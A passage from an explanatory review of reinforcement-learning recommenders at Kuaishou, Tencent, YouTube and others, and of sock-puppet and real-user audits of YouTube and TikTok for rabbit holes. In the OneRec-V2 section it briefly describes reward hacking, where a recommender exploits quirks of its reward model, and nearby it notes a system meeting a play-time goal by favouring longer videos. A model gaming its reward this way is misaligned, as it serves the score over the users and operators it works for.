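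The gains grew slowly until day 80 and sharply from then until day 100, when the gain in app openings levelled off. Cai and colleagues attribute the rise to the system's continued training. A gradual change in users' habits could produce a similar curve, and counts of openings and returns aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. Either way, a test of one or two weeks would have missed most of the effect.

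The same paper contains a rare direct comparison of discount factors, in a simulator built from Kuaishou's logs. In a stripped-down version of the system, raising γ from 0 to 0.9 cut the average time before a user returned from 2.001 to 1.961 days. The engineers' other improvements cut it further, to 1.892 days. So even in a simulation of retention, the longer horizon contributed less than the other improvements did.

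Tencent, another Chinese internet company, uses RL for a similar purpose but with a much shorter horizon. *Multi-Task Fusion via Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Recommender Systems* (Zhang, Qi and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that sets twelve ranking weights on a short-video platform with hundreds of millions of users. The system uses batch RL, which learns from a fixed set of logs and avoids choices unlike any in them, because the logs contain no evidence of how those choices would turn out.

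The "long term" in the paper's title means one session. The logs held 11.155 million interactions in 3.142 million sessions, an average of fewer than four per session, so there were seldom many later interactions to plan for. The rewards may indirectly reflect a longer horizon, because the engineers chose how much to reward each response by studying how it related to the time people later spent in the app.

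In a month of A/B testing against Bayesian optimisation, the system raised time in the app by 2.216% and the share of plays with a positive interaction, such as a like, by 9.118%. Bayesian optimisation gives everyone the same weights, so part of the gain must come from personalisation. The test also included a method that personalised the weights without planning ahead, which raised time in the app by only 0.376%. The difference between the two methods' gains is a better estimate of what RL contributed, but it reflects both planning and a different training method.

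Zhang and colleagues are unusually open about what went wrong. One RL method raised the positive-interaction rate by 16.061% but reduced time spent in the app by 0.513%. They never exposed users to another method because it had learned extreme weights that they thought could seriously harm the experience. Rewarding play time more heavily slightly increased time spent but reduced interactions, and they suggest that a system can meet a play-time goal simply by recommending longer videos.

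### OneRec and its successors

Kuaishou has since begun to replace the separate stages of its recommender with a single model. The *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes how the model represents each video as three codes, from coarse to fine, and generates the codes for its next recommendation much as a language model generates words. The model first learns to predict which videos users go on to watch. RL then shifts it towards recommendations that get high scores from a reward model, a separate network that estimates how good a recommendation is.

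By mid-2025, OneRec handled about a quarter of requests in the main Kuaishou app and its Lite version. It raised time spent in the apps by 0.54% and 1.24%, respectively. These figures compare a new architecture with an old one, so they don't show how much of the gain came from RL.

A few months later, the *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) described two weaknesses in the original RL. Scoring generated recommendations takes a lot of computation, so training could cover only a small subset of users. The recommender might also exploit quirks of the reward model to score well without getting better, a failure known as reward hacking. Version 2 also learns from users' actual responses, and it adjusts watch time for video length so that long videos aren't favored just for being long. It raised time spent in the two apps by 0.467% and 0.741% compared with the original OneRec.

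The engineers say that Version 2 achieved this without "seesaw effects", in which improving results on one goal worsens results on another. That claim can only cover the hundreds of goals that Kuaishou tracks for users, creators and the platform. Those goals may not include changes in what users want.

The most recent live results come from Brazil, where Kuaishou runs the app Kwai. *Multi-Decoder OneRec* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2027), released in July 2026 ahead of a 2027 conference, added three specialised parts to OneRec's candidate generation. One looks for videos people will watch for a long time, one for videos they will share, and one for new videos. Each fills a fixed quota of the shortlist.

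The seven-day test randomly assigned 7.32% of devices to the new version and 14.64% to the existing OneRec. Time in the app rose by 0.37%, the number of users returning on day 7 by 0.19%, and the measure for new videos by 2.09%. The gain for new videos came from a staff decision to reserve places for them, not from anything the system learned through RL.

RL trains only the watch-time part, and its reward is how long the user watched one video compared with that user's recent average. Nothing the user does after that video counts toward the reward. In an offline comparison, RL found slightly more of the videos that people went on to watch than ordinary training did, scoring 0.2031 against 0.1999. It did better because it could learn from the exact watch time, whereas the ordinary method learned only whether a viewing had passed 12 seconds. So a platform can use modern RL and report better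 retention even when its reward, like a click predictor's target, covers only the user's response to a single video.

### Facebook, Instagram, X and TikTok

The best-documented use of RL on Facebook's users concerns notifications. Rawat describes Horizon, a platform that Facebook engineers presented in 2019. It decides whether to send or drop each possible notification. It is rewarded when people are active and interact with others, and penalized for each notification it sends. The engineers adopted RL because a notification's value may appear long after it is sent. The system replaced an older one for some notifications and raised activity and what the company calls meaningful interactions. It can draw people back to Facebook, but it doesn't choose the posts in their feed.

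Public evidence suggests that the feeds use weighted formulas. Wu and colleagues list Meta among the companies that compute a weighted sum of predicted responses and search for good weights, citing Meta's engineering posts about Facebook's News Feed and Instagram's Explore page. A company that fits this description could still use RL. The list also includes Kuaishou, and the paper cited for it describes using RL to set the weights so that people return sooner. As with X's published formula, the company may have accounted for long-term effects when it chose the weights.

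X disclosed more about its weights in 2023 than in 2026. Twitter, as X was then called, published much of its recommendation code in March 2023, with documentation that listed the weights in use. According to the documentation, staff adjusted the weights from time to time to improve platform metrics, which it did not name. Neither the 2023 nor the 2026 release describes long-horizon RL in the ranking.

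TikTok is even harder to classify, because none of the engineering papers discussed here describes its recommender's reward or horizon. Cai and colleagues mention it alongside Kuaishou and YouTube Shorts as an app of the same type, and methods that work for one would presumably work for another, but companies can train recommenders for similar products differently.

### Disclosed methods and measured outcomes

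The table covers systems that choose or rank what users see, as well as Facebook's notifications. The dates matter because companies often replace these systems and seldom announce when they retire one.

| Platform and component | Disclosed training | Horizon | Outcomes measured | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube, candidate generator | REINFORCE | 4–10 hours | Viewing time, videos viewed | Chen and colleagues, 2019 |
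| YouTube, homepage ranking (test) | SlateQ | Days, number undisclosed | Engagement time | Ie and colleagues, 2019 |
| YouTube, ranking on Watch, Home and Shorts | RL on recent user histories | Undisclosed, probably a few days at most | The company's satisfaction metric | Wu and colleagues, 2024 |
| Tencent short video, ranking weights | Batch RL | One session | Time in app, positive interactions | Zhang and colleagues, 2022 |
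| Kuaishou, ranking weights | RL on gaps between sessions | About 20 sessions | App openings, daily users, retention | Cai and colleagues, 2023 |
| Kuaishou, OneRec | Generative model with RL | Unclear | Time in app, seven-day activity | *OneRec Technical Report*, 2025 |
| Kwai Brazil, candidate generation | RL for the watch-time part | One video | Time in app, retention, interactions, new videos | Wang, Liu and colleagues, July 2026 |
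| Facebook, notifications | RL | Beyond the decision to send, length unclear | Activity, interactions | Rawat, 2026, on a 2019 system |
| Facebook and Instagram, feeds | Weighted predictions | Unclear | – | Wu and colleagues, 2024, citing posts up to 2023 |
| X, "For You" feed | Weighted predictions | Response to each post; aim of the weights undisclosed | – | X's code releases, 2023 and 2026 |
| TikTok, "For You" feed | Not established | Not established | – | – |

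The table leaves out the Spotify and Pinterest systems described earlier, which also pursue long-term goals.

Kuaishou's RLUR and YouTube's ranking systems therefore fit the claim best. The other RL systems in the table optimize over hours, a session or a single video, or their horizon is unclear.

None of the published results above concerns preferences, polarization or wellbeing. YouTube's satisfaction metric comes closest, but Wu and colleagues describe it as satisfaction with what people watched, and a person can be satisfied with each video and still sleep badly or gradually come to like things they would once have rejected. Several of the other papers use engagement as a sign of satisfaction, as Spotify's engineers did. Cai and colleagues, for instance, say that retention reflects satisfaction.

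YouTube kept two randomly assigned groups on different horizons for three weeks, and Kuaishou kept its groups separate for more than 100 days. Either company could have ended its test with a questionnaire or the neutral menu described earlier, but neither paper reports doing so.

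## Audits with automated accounts

Outsiders can't run A/B tests on YouTube or TikTok, but they can run sock puppets, which are scripted accounts that pose as users. If two sock puppets behave differently and their feeds diverge by more than chance would explain, the platform has responded to the behaviour. Much of the evidence about rabbit holes comes from this method. Yet auditors of the same platform have often reached opposite conclusions, and many of their disagreements come from differences in their scripts.

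### From a new account to a finding

An auditor starts by creating accounts that look ordinary to the platform. Staying logged out is easier, but Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, found in trial runs that YouTube's recommendations responded to viewing history differently for logged-out visitors than for logged-in users. On TikTok, auditors also choose between the website and the app. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, note that most earlier audits used the website, although about two thirds of TikTok's traffic comes from mobile devices, and that nobody has established whether the website and app give similar recommendations.

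Platforms also try to detect bots. In *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) gave each account its own Samsung phone, a false GPS position and a matching network address. Even so, only 323 of their 567 runs succeeded. If one type of account fails more often than another, results from the successful runs can be biased.

Next, the auditor seeds an interest, usually by having the account watch videos on one topic. A weak seed may have no effect. In a pilot for *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections*, Yan and Wu (2026) had accounts passively watch many partisan videos, and TikTok's recommendations barely changed. They then made the accounts search for partisan channels by name before watching, and 17 of 20 passed a check that their feeds leaned the intended way. Yan and Wu could reasonably drop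 the other three because they were studying comments, but doing so in an audit of the feed itself would exaggerate the personalisation.

Too strong a seed also misleads. Hosseinmardi and colleagues object that some audits assume viewing far more extreme than any real user's. Such an audit may accurately describe what the platform would show someone with that viewing history, but not what it shows real users.

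An automated account responds to recommendations by a fixed rule, such as always playing the top suggestion, or finishing every video on its topic and skipping the rest. A bot that likes every political video and leaves every other video within two seconds gives the platform a much clearer signal than a person who watches half of most videos.

Some auditors classify recommended videos by giving every video from a channel the same label, which is quick but mislabels some videos from channels with mixed output. Others score each video individually. Many auditors now use large language models, which can label tens of thousands of videos but usually work from text. Ibrahim and colleagues could obtain transcripts for only 26.2% of the recommendations they recorded, and their classification ignored anything a video conveyed only through images.

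Finally, the auditor compares the accounts with a control. Two accounts with identical histories still get somewhat different feeds, so an audit has to measure that noise. In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) measured it by running pairs of accounts that behaved identically. Kaplan and colleagues "cloned" accounts by replaying one account's network traffic to give several new accounts the same viewing history. TikTok treated the clones indistinguishably, so the researchers could change one behaviour at a time.

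The comparison also has to count accounts rather than videos, because recommendations to the same account are not independent observations. Each depends on what the account did before. *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* reports that some recent sock-puppet audits total each account's exposure before testing, while others adjust their margins of error for the grouping of recommendations by account.

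### Paths to extreme content on YouTube

By 2019, journalists and campaigners were alleging that YouTube led viewers step by step from mainstream commentary to the far right. *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (Horta Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues, 2019) was an early large-scale test of this claim. The researchers sorted 349 channels into established media and three political communities. The "Intellectual Dark Web" were academics and podcast hosts who discussed controversial subjects. Members of the "Alt-lite" denied being white supremacists but often entertained related ideas, and the "Alt-right" promoted ideas such as a white ethnostate.

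The researchers collected more than two million recommendations between May and July 2019 and built a network linking each channel to the channels YouTube recommended alongside it. Instead of using sock puppets, they simulated visitors who took five random steps through this network. Visitors who started at an Alt-lite channel came across an Alt-right channel about 4% of the time when they followed channel recommendations and about 0.05% of the time when they followed video recommendations. The video figure is probably too high, because more than three quarters of the video recommendations led to channels outside the study, and the simulated visitors never followed those.

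The same paper has stronger evidence that audiences moved. Among people who commented only on Alt-lite or Intellectual Dark Web videos in 2017 and were still commenting in 2018, about 12% had by then commented on an Alt-right video, compared with roughly 4% of those who began with established media. Comments are a reasonable sign of approval here, since only 5 of the 900 that the researchers checked criticised the video. But people can move for many reasons, and Horta Ribeiro and colleagues say their data give little insight into why. They also note that personalised recommendations might look completely different.

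Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, added personalisation on an enormous scale. They trained 100,000 sock puppets, each of which watched 100 videos from one of five political categories for 30 seconds apiece. To place a video on the political scale, they looked at people who had shared it on Twitter and counted the well-known left-wing (L) and right-wing (R) accounts those people followed:

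slant = (R − L) / (R + L)

A video whose sharers follow 30 left-wing and 90 right-wing accounts scores (90 − 30) / 120 = 0.5. The scale runs from −1 to +1, and scores of 0.6 or higher count as very right.

The researchers recorded each puppet's homepage and then had it follow the "up next" recommendations for 20 videos. The homepages largely matched the puppets' training. The top recommendation was very left for 58.0% of the very-left puppets and very right for 65.5% of the very-right ones. Over the first eight recommendations, the shares fell to 33.6% and 48.0%, and both groups also got some videos from the other side of the political spectrum.

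Following the recommendations made little difference to how extreme the videos were. The average slant of the like-minded videos moved from −0.75 to −0.79 for the very-left puppets and from 0.77 to 0.79 for the very-right ones. But the very-right puppets got 37% more very-right videos by the end of the trail, and there was no such increase for the very-left group.

Recommendations of channels that earlier researchers had listed as extremist, conspiratorial or otherwise problematic rose from 1.2% of the total at the first step to 2.5% at the tenth, then fell. Over the whole trail, 36.1% of the puppets met at least one such channel. Even with only a 2% chance at each step, a third of accounts would meet one within 20 steps. The list is also broad, since it includes the Intellectual Dark Web and a category called "Socialist" as well as white nationalists and followers of the QAnon conspiracy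 theory.

Haroon and colleagues conclude that YouTube has a right-wing bias, partly because even their centrist puppets saw more right-leaning than left-leaning videos. Another audit, *YouTube's recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States*, used 360 bots in six political groups and found the opposite. The two audits classified accounts and videos differently, and where an auditor places the centre affects which way a feed appears to lean.

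Personalisation doesn't always follow the interest that an account signals. Some parents in Kyrgyzstan fear that YouTube encourages their children to speak Russian instead of Kyrgyz, and Escher, Yrysov and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Empire Amplifier*. Local research assistants labelled the language of 10,741 videos. Accounts that had watched a series of Kyrgyz cartoons tended to get fewer Kyrgyz recommendations than new accounts did. The results were similar in the capital and in a village where few people speak Russian. The audit confirms the exposure that could shift children's preferences towards Russian, but no children took part, so it didn't measure whether their preferences changed.

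### Counterfactual bots

A bot that follows recommendations to a partisan video doesn't show that the recommender is responsible for anyone's partisan viewing, because the person it imitates might have watched something more partisan if left to choose. Hosseinmardi and colleagues designed an audit that compares what bots watch by following recommendations with what users would choose themselves.

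The study used the desktop browsing records of 87,988 Americans, collected between October 2021 and December 2022. The researchers selected 125 sequences of 120 videos watched by real users, deliberately including many heavy viewers of far-right channels. For each sequence, four bots watched the first 60 videos in the original order, so YouTube had the same information about all four. One bot then watched the remaining 60 videos in the sequence. The other three, the "counterfactual bots", each followed recommendations by a different rule: take the top video in the sidebar, a random one from the sidebar, or a random one from the homepage.

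The researchers define the part of viewing due to the person's choice as a difference:

preference = partisanship of what the person watched − partisanship of what the rule-following bot watched

Suppose that 40 of a person's next 60 videos were strongly partisan, while a bot with the same history that only followed recommendations got 25 such videos out of 60. An ordinary audit would report only the bot's 25 and might blame YouTube for them. The comparison shows that the person chose 15 more than the recommendations alone would have supplied. If the bot had got 50, the recommendations would have been more partisan than the person's own choices. Differences in earlier taste can't explain the gap, because both started with the same history.

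On average, the counterfactual bots watched less partisan videos than the people did. The gap was small for centrists and grew with the amount of far-right content in a person's history. In a regression that controlled for that history, the baseline gap was 0.047 for homepage recommendations, 0.029 for the top of the sidebar and 0.016 for random sidebar choices, compared with a standard deviation of 0.08 in video partisanship. The gap didn't change meaningfully over the 60 videos, so the bots were not moving toward increasingly extreme content. A further experiment with far-left viewing gave similar results.

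The researchers also found that people who had just watched several far-right videos in quick succession went on to watch more partisan content than bots with the same history. This suggests that the burst reflected a change in the people's interests rather than an overreaction by YouTube.

Another experiment measured how quickly YouTube stops recommending far-right videos after a user's viewing becomes moderate. Bots with a far-right history switched to watching what a moderate user had watched. Far-right recommendations disappeared from the sidebar after the bots had watched 30 to 40 of these videos, but a few remained on the homepage after 90. A longer far-right history slowed the change on the homepage but not in the sidebar.

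These results conflict with Haroon and colleagues' findings less than the headlines suggest. Both teams found that recommendations reflect a partisan viewing history, and the homepages in Haroon's audit were less partisan than the videos used to train the puppets. Neither team found a large increase in political extremity along the trail of recommendations. The far-right viewers in Hosseinmardi's study can get a feed that is partisan by most people's standards but more moderate than what they choose themselves.

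The design separates choice from recommendation only after the bots' viewing diverges. It treats any taste the person had by then as their own preference, even if two years of YouTube recommendations created it. This kind of audit therefore can't rule out the slow preference shift that critics of long-horizon training describe. The real user's later viewing also took place on YouTube, so the audit doesn't compare the bots with someone who had no recommender.

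The bots compressed months of viewing into two or three days by shortening both the videos and the pauses between them. Hosseinmardi and colleagues doubt that this affected the results but can't rule it out. It could matter for a ranker that takes the time between visits into account, as the one in YouTube's SlateQ test did.

All these audits cover a platform that had tested long-horizon RL by 2019. That year, the platform also changed its recommendations to reduce viewing of what it calls borderline content. The auditors could not tell which recommendations RL had influenced, or whether the recommendations would have been different without it.

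### Sixty-eight accounts on TikTok

TikTok says that its "For You" feed responds to deliberate signals, such as likes, and implicit ones, such as watching a video to the end. It does not disclose how the feed is trained, so auditors have to treat the training as a black box. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (Pecher, Tuna and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed recent attempt to look for rabbit holes.

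One audit used 68 automated accounts, all posing as Americans aged 18 to 24, which encountered more than 80,000 different videos. Four of its five topics were polarising: the flat-earth conspiracy theory, vaccines, climate change and US politics. The fifth, cooking, was neutral. For each polarising topic, half the accounts took one side and half the other.

Each account spent a day searching for and watching videos on its topic, then waited a day. After that, it spent up to about an hour a day on the feed, in most cases for 15 days. A language model, GPT-4.1, classified each video by topic and by the side it took, using the description, the author's name, any on-screen text and a transcript of the sound. If both matched the account's interests, the account watched the whole video, liked it and bookmarked it. Otherwise it moved on after a second or two.

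Pecher and colleagues measured three kinds of drift:

- **Preference-aligned drift** is a change in the share of the feed that matches any of the account's interests, including cooking.
- **Polarisation-topic drift** is a change in the balance between the polarising topic and cooking.
- **Polarisation-stance drift** is a change in the balance between the two sides of the polarising topic.

Researchers trained 32 accounts on both cooking and a polarising topic. Videos on these two topics soon made up about 70% of the feed, but nearly all of them were about cooking. After three days, the researchers had the accounts watch another 25 videos on the polarising topic, but this had little effect.

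Another 32 accounts trained only on a polarising topic, although they still watched and liked any cooking videos they came across. Their feeds depended heavily on the topic.

| Topic | Topic videos recommended to eight accounts | How the feed developed |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 6 | Mostly unrelated videos at first, then cooking |
| Vaccines | 126 | A few vaccine videos at the start, then increasingly cooking |
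| Flat earth | 735 | Flat-earth videos increased at first; cooking dominated after five days |
| US politics | 5,117 | Politics stayed ahead of cooking throughout |

The counts in the paper's appendix are lower, but the topics come in the same order. Pecher and colleagues describe a neutralising effect for the first three topics. For US politics, TikTok reinforced the interest from early on and then kept a steady balance between politics and cooking, except for two periods when it tried out other material.

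The neutralising effect came partly from the accounts' own rule, which rewarded TikTok for every cooking video. Cooking is very popular, so a system that optimised only for reliable engagement would have moved towards it. Popularity is probably not the whole explanation, because the researchers found that hashtags about vaccines were about as popular as those about US politics, yet the feeds were very different. TikTok may also be deliberately limiting some topics. While choosing search terms, the team found that TikTok blocked some because of their subject, often climate change. Such limits would be a moderation policy and would give little evidence of how TikTok trains its ranking.

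When an issue had two sides, TikTok mostly showed accounts videos from the side they had trained on. In US politics, it showed left-leaning and right-leaning accounts similar numbers of videos from their own side and an occasional one from the other, with no drift towards either side. It showed accounts that trained on videos attacking vaccines an average of only two videos about vaccines over the 15 days. Accounts that trained on videos debunking the flat earth got eight about that topic, so the scarcity wasn't limited to misinformation.

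The remaining four accounts were trained on content from both sides of US politics and ran for nine days in January 2026. They got far more left-leaning than right-leaning videos. On a scale from −1 (all left) to +1 (all right), the balance moved from about −0.7 to −0.8. If the scale is a simple difference in shares, left-leaning videos rose from about 85% to 90% of the political videos.

Pecher and colleagues report a p-value of about 2 in 10²² for this preference, which overstates the evidence from four accounts. The kind of rank test they used can't give a p-value below about 0.03 when comparing four values with four others, so the calculation must have treated many observations from each account as independent. The researchers themselves suggest that political events that month may explain the result.

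The classifier correctly identified the topic of 95 to 98% of test videos and the side of 90 to 100%. But the team had found those videos through TikTok's search, which probably returned clearer examples than the feed did. Errors are also more serious here than in an ordinary audit, because when the classifier mislabels a video, the account wrongly likes or skips it, which changes the account's later recommendations.

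The audit shows that TikTok can fill a feed with political videos for an account that engages with them. Even for US politics, though, it didn't measure whether the videos became more extreme. A calm explanation of a Democratic tax plan and a furious attack on Republican voters would both count as left-leaning.

### The 2024 election

Ibrahim and colleagues had found a skew in the opposite direction. Their accounts, located in New York, Texas and Georgia, first watched up to 400 Democratic or Republican videos and then watched the feed for six days. Over 27 weeks, the researchers recorded 284,093 recommendations. Three language models classified those with transcripts by majority vote.

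Republican accounts received about 11.5% more content favouring their own side than Democratic accounts did. Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more content from the opposing side than Republican accounts did, mostly attacks on Democrats rather than praise for Republicans. The rate of anti-Democratic videos on Democratic accounts was 14.2%, compared with 5.8% for anti-Republican videos on Republican accounts.

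The popularity of Republican videos, as measured by public figures, doesn't fully explain the skew. The researchers built 48 models of what TikTok would recommend if it relied on figures such as likes, comments, plays and follower counts, and these models predicted a smaller skew than the actual one. But TikTok also records how long people watch each video, which outsiders can't see. If viewers of all kinds tended to finish videos attacking Democrats, ranking by watch time could produce the skew without any political intention.

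The choice of seed channels may have contributed too. The team matched Democratic and Republican channels by followers and likes, but 8 of the 12 Democratic channels belonged to officeholders, while the Republican ones more often belonged to independent creators. TikTok might have associated officeholders and independent creators with different audiences for reasons other than party.

Both groups of accounts saw more content from their own side as the election approached. The researchers replaced the accounts every week, so this increase isn't evidence that a feed becomes more partisan the longer an account is used. Accounts created in October had more partisan feeds than accounts created in May, which could reflect what people were posting before the election.

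A sock-puppet audit of X during the same campaign also found an advantage for the right. The audit used 120 accounts and found that right-leaning authors gained the most from being shown to people who didn't follow them, according to the summary in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues, 2025). As with TikTok, too little is public about how the feed was trained at the time to connect the result with a particular horizon.

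The TikTok audits don't necessarily contradict each other. Ibrahim's accounts ran on phones in 2024, while Pecher's ran on the website in late 2025 and early 2026, under a Republican president. The accounts also had different seeds, and all of Pecher's search terms for US politics were about Donald Trump, from his "achievements" on one side to his "controversies" on the other. Each audit is good evidence of what certain new accounts received in a certain period, but not that TikTok permanently favours one party.

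### Mental-health content and user controls

Campaign groups have reported much more alarming results for teenagers. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, in *Deadly by Design* (2022), and Amnesty International, in *Driven into Darkness* (2023), tested TikTok with accounts registered as 13-year-olds that showed an interest in subjects such as body image or mental health. Both reported that TikTok soon recommended more videos on these subjects, including some about suicide. The European Commission has raised similar concerns about rabbit holes in its case against TikTok.

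The findings of academic audits are less consistent. Yan and Wu describe a 2025 study by Gong and colleagues in which TikTok recommended increasingly similar videos to accounts interested in food or beauty. The study found no progression towards extreme content for accounts interested in mental health. Pecher and colleagues cite a 2025 audit by Xue and colleagues that found no difference between youth and adult accounts in exposure to harmful content.

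These findings can both be true. A test account that responds only to sad videos gives TikTok little else to recommend, whereas Pecher's accounts always had cooking as an alternative. The studies also measured different outcomes. A feed can contain a lot of material about depression without becoming more extreme over time, and "mental-health content" can mean anything from a therapist's advice to a video that romanticises suicide. The campaign groups' tests are useful evidence that a vulnerable teenager could get such a feed, but they can't show how many do.

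Kaplan and colleagues used cloned TikTok accounts to test whether users can get rid of a topic in their feed, with cooking, fitness and sports betting as examples. Each account first built up an interest over 200 videos. Some clones then skipped videos on the topic, while others marked them "Not Interested", an option that TikTok hides in a menu. Both methods reduced the topic's share of the feed, and marking videos usually reduced it more.

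In the last stage, some clones started watching the topic again. Many of their feeds soon filled with it, more often for cooking and fitness than for sports betting. The researchers call this a relapse. Someone trying to give up dieting videos could undo earlier efforts by watching them again for one evening. However, TikTok was responding to what the account had just done, and a myopic ranker could behave the same way.

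Personalisation also occurs in comment sections. Yan and Wu compared the comments that left-leaning and right-leaning accounts saw under 65 politically neutral videos about the 2024 election. The accounts saw nearly the same comments, but the order differed markedly for a quarter of the videos. An auditor who records only which videos appear would miss this difference.

### When the platform or the bot changes

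Audits go out of date quickly. Mosnar and colleagues spent about nine person-months trying to repeat earlier TikTok audits. One of these, more than three years old, had found that following an account affected recommendations most. In early 2025, watch time had the strongest effect, and following accounts didn't seem to work on the website, even for genuine users.

The team also requested the data that TikTok held on its bots. In some scenarios TikTok appeared to have disregarded a bot's likes and follows, so an auditor might wrongly conclude that likes have no effect for any user. Findings could also reverse when the researchers changed how they measured similarity between feeds, or made small changes to the bots' interests or habits. However, the results held when the researchers repeated some of their tests within a short period. The method can therefore be reliable for a given script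 at a given time, but the results may not tell us much about other users or later versions of the platform.

Most of these audits are too short to test claims about long-horizon training. Ibrahim's accounts ran for a week and most of Pecher's for about 16 days, whereas the effect of Kuaishou's retention system kept growing for 100 days. Automated accounts also return to the app on a schedule set by their scripts, regardless of what they were recommended. An auditor can therefore record what a retention-trained system shows these accounts, but not whether its recommendations bring anyone back.

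A sock puppet has no views or moods that a feed could change, as Haroon and colleagues and Ibrahim and colleagues both acknowledge. Measuring such changes requires human participants. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, participants chose videos from either slanted or balanced recommendations while researchers tracked their political attitudes.

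## Audits of real users' feeds

Auditors can also record the feeds of real users, who have years of history on a platform, follow accounts they chose and can say how they react to each post. But few of these audits alter what users see, so they provide little evidence of how a feed changes its users over months.

### Extensions, donations and browsing panels

A browser extension is a small program that volunteers add to their web browser. It can copy every post that loads on a page, including those the user scrolls past, and some extensions also hide or reorder posts. Extensions don't work inside phone apps, and only people willing to let researchers read their feeds will install one.

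In a data donation, users ask a platform for its record of their activity and pass the file to researchers. European users have a legal right to this record. For the Danish study *What the tech giants don't want you to know*, by Analyse & Tal, 219 people donated more than 17 million data points, mainly from TikTok and YouTube.

Donated files cover phone use and go back months, but they have gaps. According to *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025), TikTok supplies only the last 180 days of viewing, listing each video's address and start time. Researchers have to estimate how long someone watched each video by checking when the next one started. They have to fetch the videos separately, and some no longer exist. If TikTok deleted some of these for breaking its rules, the audit will miss some of the most harmful material.

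When the same team invited 1,590 survey participants to donate their TikTok data, only 430 signed up, and 203 of those never came back, most likely because they worried about privacy. That left at most 227 people, or one in seven of those invited. People with distressing or embarrassing histories may be especially reluctant to share them.

A browsing panel is a group of people who let a company log the web pages they visit. The log shows which video a person opened and which page they came from, so researchers can tell whether a link on a news site or a YouTube recommendation led them there. It doesn't show the recommendations the person ignored. Panels can be very large, like the one used for the counterfactual bots.

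### How viewers reach extreme channels on YouTube

Viewing records suggest that many people who watch extreme videos on YouTube were already looking for them. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* summarises two of the main studies. In 2021, Hosseinmardi and colleagues tracked the browsing of a large representative sample and found that people often reached videos through links on other websites rather than recommendations. They concluded that the consumption of radical content reflects people's preferences both on and off YouTube. In 2023, Annie Chen and colleagues studied a national sample using browser plug-ins and found that few people watched extreme content, and that those who did tended to subscribe to the channels that posted it. Watching such content was also associated with hostile attitudes towards women.

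*Systematic review*, an overview of research on YouTube and problematic content, cites a plug-in study in which 9.2% of participants watched a video from an extremist channel and 22.1% watched one from the "Alternative Influence Network". That network ranges from white nationalists to people who call themselves conservatives or libertarians, so the 22.1% isn't the share of participants who saw extremist content.

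The same review found that six of seven studies implicate YouTube's recommender in pathways to extremist content. This conflicts less with the viewing records than it seems to. One of those studies found that extremist videos could be within two clicks of videos made to counter extremism, but this does not show how many people follow that path.

Subscriptions don't rule out the recommender's influence, however. Someone may have subscribed to a channel because YouTube suggested it a year earlier, and *Short-term exposure* acknowledges that recommendations could be responsible for a viewer's first contact with extreme content. Like the bot audits, these studies can't show which suggestions RL influenced.

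### Months of TikTok histories

*TikTok and the Art of Personalization* (Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues, 2024) examined how closely TikTok's feed follows what people have done, using the first 1,000 videos in the histories donated by 220 people. The researchers sorted the videos into "exploit" recommendations, which match something in the user's past behaviour, and "explore" recommendations, which don't. A video counted as a match if, for example, its creator had also made one of the previous 50 videos, or if it shared a hashtag with a recent video that the user had liked or watched to the end.

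Slightly more than half of the videos matched, but some matches happen by chance because popular hashtags appear on so many videos. When the researchers shuffled videos between users, about 20% still matched, as did 31% for bots that behaved at random. After allowing for chance, they concluded that past behaviour accounts for between 30% and 50% of recommendations. A large part of the TikTok feed therefore consisted of videos with no visible connection to the user's past behaviour.

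Vombatkere and colleagues also conclude that liking videos and following accounts are the main drivers of personalisation. The quarter of users with the most personalised feeds liked 14% of their videos, compared with 3% in the least personalised quarter. Videos from followed accounts made up 30% and 2% of their feeds, respectively. This comparison is partly circular because a video can count as personalised if it resembles one the user liked, so people who like more videos will have more "personalised" feeds even if TikTok ignores their likes.

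A later study, *Counting How the Seconds Count* (Masood, Kannan and colleagues, 2025), followed people for much longer. It collected viewing histories from 100 users, covering between 170 and 450 days. A typical donor watched a thousand videos in about three days. Hashtags can mislead, since one like "#reddye" appears on videos about both hair and food. The researchers therefore had an AI model process the pictures and sound of 2.65 million videos, and sorted these into 100 clusters of similar content. To check the clusters, they showed 22 people two sets of videos and asked which set's videos were more alike. People picked the set from a single cluster 85% of the time.

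On an average day, TikTok recommended videos from about 52 clusters, but users spent half their viewing time on five of them. About four of a user's top five clusters changed from one day to the next, and over 160 days the top five took up only about 22% of viewing time. Daily concentration neither rose nor fell over the period, though it should have risen if TikTok had been steadily narrowing people's viewing to fewer subjects.

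This is some of the best evidence against a general rabbit hole on TikTok, but the clusters are coarse. One contains people talking into microphones, and another clips from talk shows and newsrooms. A user could move from mainstream commentary to conspiracy theories within either one. Some of the daily turnover is probably also noise, because a few long videos can push a cluster into a day's top five.

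Contrary to common belief, Masood and colleagues found that liking a TikTok video did not immediately bring more videos like it. The ten videos after a liked video resembled it less than the ten before it, perhaps because people tend to like something after a run of similar videos. The comparison covered at most the next 100 videos, about a third of a day's viewing, so TikTok could still respond to likes over a longer period.

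In another part of the study, the researchers used a browser extension to hide some videos from people's feeds without telling them. Hiding 5% made no detectable difference, but hiding 30% reduced the average engagement rating from 5.26 to 4.79 on a seven-point scale. They suggest that TikTok orders videos deliberately and that random gaps disrupt the order. A system trained by RL on whole sessions might produce such an order, but so would a simple rule against showing similar videos in a row.

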